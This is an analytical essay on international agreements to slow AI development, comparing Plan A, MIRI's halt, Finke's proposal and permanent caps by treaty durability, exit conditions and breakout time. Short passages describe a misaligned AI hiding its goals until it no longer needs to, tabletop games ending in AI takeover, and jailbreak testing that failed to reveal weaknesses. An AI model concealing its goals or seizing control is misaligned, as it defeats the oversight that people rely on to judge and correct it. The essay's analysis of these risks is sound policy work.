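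His survey of earlier treaties includes two clauses that might suit an AI agreement. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred countries from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years and then required a year's notice. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also requires twelve months' notice, and a country at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. Kokotajlo names a war over Taiwan as one event that might destroy a deal between the United States and China, so a similar clause would address a real danger, though a government at war would be especially unlikely to obey it.

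### Knowing when the danger is over

Any plan with an exit needs a way to tell when to exit. Finke judges possible exit conditions by how well they track the risk, whether all the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the risk best, but there is little precedent for making a treaty depend on it.

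A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the dangers differently and refuse to sign if they had to accept the council's verdict.

Narrower technical tests would leave less to judgement, but they can mislead. Finke describes one in which testers with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that had used the first result as its condition for relaxing limits would have relaxed them too soon.

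A period without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence too, because the limits would have kept the most dangerous systems from existing. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident on purpose. Companies would have an incentive to end the limits by meeting the wording of a condition without making their systems safe.

Nobody can yet write a good condition for ending the limits, so Finke's decision to leave the task to a later organisation is sensible. But governments would sign without knowing what that condition would be, and they would have to agree on it years later, when relations between them might be worse.

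### Setting the plans against the treaty record

Plan A's own designers seem to expect it to be fragile. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 per cent. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.5 per cent a year, close to the top of the range estimated from the four nuclear treaties. Both figures include damage short of a lapse, so the designers' estimate for a lapse alone would be lower.

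The table shows the chance that each plan's limits would last as long as the plan requires, based on that estimate and two of the failure rates from past treaties.

| Plan | Years needed | Four nuclear treaties (2.3% a year) | Three bilateral treaties (4.0% a year) | Plan A's own estimate (6.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke, first term | 5 | 89% | 82% | 72% |
| Finke, with extension | 7 | 85% | 76% | 63% |
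| Plan A | 10 | 80% | 67% | 52% |
| MIRI's halt, if it took 20 years | 20 | 64% | 45% | 27% |
| MIRI's halt, if it took 40 years | 40 | 40% | 21% | 7% |
| A permanent cap, after a century | 100 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

Finke's plan looks best in the table partly because it has the most modest goal. He expects only that after five or seven years governments would have a better idea of what to do next, and the danger might still be as great as ever.

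A fixed number of years is also a crude measure, because nobody knows when an exit would be ready. Suppose instead that each year an exit has a constant chance *a* of becoming available, while the agreement has a failure rate λ. The chance that the exit comes first is roughly

a ÷ (a + λ)

If an exit would take ten years on average, its yearly chance, *a*, is 10 per cent. The probability that it comes before the treaty fails is then 81, 71 or 61 per cent, depending on which of the three failure rates applies. If an exit would take 40 years on average, the figures fall to 52, 38 and 28 per cent. Halving the failure rate improves these odds as much as doubling *a*, so alignment researchers and diplomats working on the treaty would both be raising the chance that the exit comes first.

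Kokotajlo's choice of plan depends partly on how long he thinks agreements can last. He says there would be a strong argument for something much closer to a full shutdown if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades. He would want a faster plan if even a ten-year slowdown depended on trusting China.

Friedman doubts that better monitoring would make Plan A much more durable. Inspectors can establish whether a country has broken a rule, but they cannot give it a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. This is a good objection, and it fits the end of the ABM Treaty, which the United States left without accusing Russia of a violation. But monitoring could still prevent collapses that begin with a false suspicion of cheating.

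### Keeping breakout time long

Breakout time is how long a country would need to build the forbidden system after it left the agreement or began to cheat. A slowdown can shorten this time. In Kokotajlo's example, a country is a year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. If it keeps building data centres, it might be only a month away by 2033. In that case, the longer the agreement lasted, the less time anyone would have to respond when it ended.

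Besides its kill switches, Plan A has a cruder safeguard, in which the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. Each country could then seize or destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's home territory. Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that the exposed data centres might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. Kokotajlo thinks that if these countries refused, others would volunteer, because hosting would bring them money and influence.

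The threat of destruction might also lose force with time. A government that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own, and the economic damage would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI. A country could therefore race ahead and gamble that nobody would accept these losses to stop it. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen if other governments thought the danger was only moderate. He still considers a deal that failed this way better than no deal, because people would have had several more years to study the problem.

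Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests the opposite approach of stopping the growth of computing power while letting algorithms improve. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would have to build new data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. He prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because he expects new kinds of AI to be more likely than larger versions of existing ones to defeat safety techniques. Extra computing power would also let developers use safer but less efficient designs. Those are real advantages, but he can count on them only while the agreement holds, and Davidson's version would be safer if it collapsed.

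Some readers of Plan A want governments to go further and dismantle the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding that industry would probably take years, so breakout would be very slow. Dismantling it would also make hidden chips more valuable. One co-author replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might gain a real one if everyone else had given up their chips.

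The notice periods for withdrawal in the MIRI and Finke proposals differ because they guard against different countries. Twelve months would give the remaining members time to stop a country that was leaving, while four months would let members leave quickly enough to stay ahead of a country that had never joined. The longer period would make more sense if nearly every country with advanced chips belonged to the agreement.

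### Limits with no planned end

Finke cites a 2023 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre as an example of the view that humanity should never develop AI above a certain level. In *Keep the Future Human*, a longer version from 2025, Aguirre proposed a hard cap of 10^27 operations on training, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and a second cap on how fast a system could run. Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, organised a statement that tens of thousands of people signed. As MIRI's researchers report, the statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports building it. The ban could end under these conditions, but they are demanding enough that it might never do so.

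The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays have serious drawbacks. He considers only the interests of people alive today, all of whom will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. Kokotajlo compares even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

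His preference for speed depends heavily on leaving out future generations, who would lose far more from human extinction than from superintelligence arriving a few decades later.

His warning about badly run pauses is harder to dismiss, and the AI Futures Project has seen something similar in its tabletop games. About ten of these games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players restricted computing power without monitoring how developers used it, and several years passed with little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions and raced ahead, and misaligned AI took over. This is too few games to estimate how likely that outcome is, but they illustrate how a country could bear all the burdens of a pause and end up no safer.

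### The case for relying on a permanent regime

The case for a permanent regime begins with the unreliability of the proposed conditions for ending it. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so researchers could declare alignment solved when it was not. Enhanced humans, another proposed condition, are decades away, if they are possible at all. A government that allowed superintelligence in the mistaken belief that it was safe might never be able to reverse the mistake, whereas if the limits lapsed, there could still be time to restore them. On this view, it is safer to keep renewing the restrictions than to rely on a judgement that someone has made superintelligence safe.

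Supporters can also point out that no single treaty would have to last a century, because governments could sign ten-year agreements and keep renewing them. Covering a century would take nine renewals. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of success, and no agreement failed during its term, the chance of lasting the full century would be 39 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance at each renewal, it would be 91 per cent.

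The regime could also have several layers. Kokotajlo now wishes his scenario had shown the United States regulating AI at home first and then asking China to do the same. Such domestic laws would remain in force if a treaty lapsed. Friedman likewise recommends starting with narrow duties, limited inspections and laws that can survive a change of leadership. Over time, officials and companies might treat the limits as normal, much as most countries treat going without nuclear weapons.

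These arguments show that a regime could outlast its first treaty, but they don't justify counting on it to last indefinitely. A 99 per cent chance of renewal would be far better than the record of strategic arms control, where agreements expired three times with no successor ready. The layers might fail together, because a government that wanted to leave the treaty could also repeal its domestic laws. Better algorithms would weaken every layer that depends on counting chips. A secret project that posed little threat for a few years could become dangerous over several decades, and preventing that might require increasingly intrusive surveillance.

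The argument about false exits is still a good reason to demand strong evidence before anyone lifts the limits, and to avoid writing a fixed end date into an agreement. It isn't a reason to stop looking for an exit, because the regime might lapse before anyone had found one. MIRI and the AI Futures Project both want an exit, but they disagree about whether the world could hold the limits long enough to reach MIRI's.
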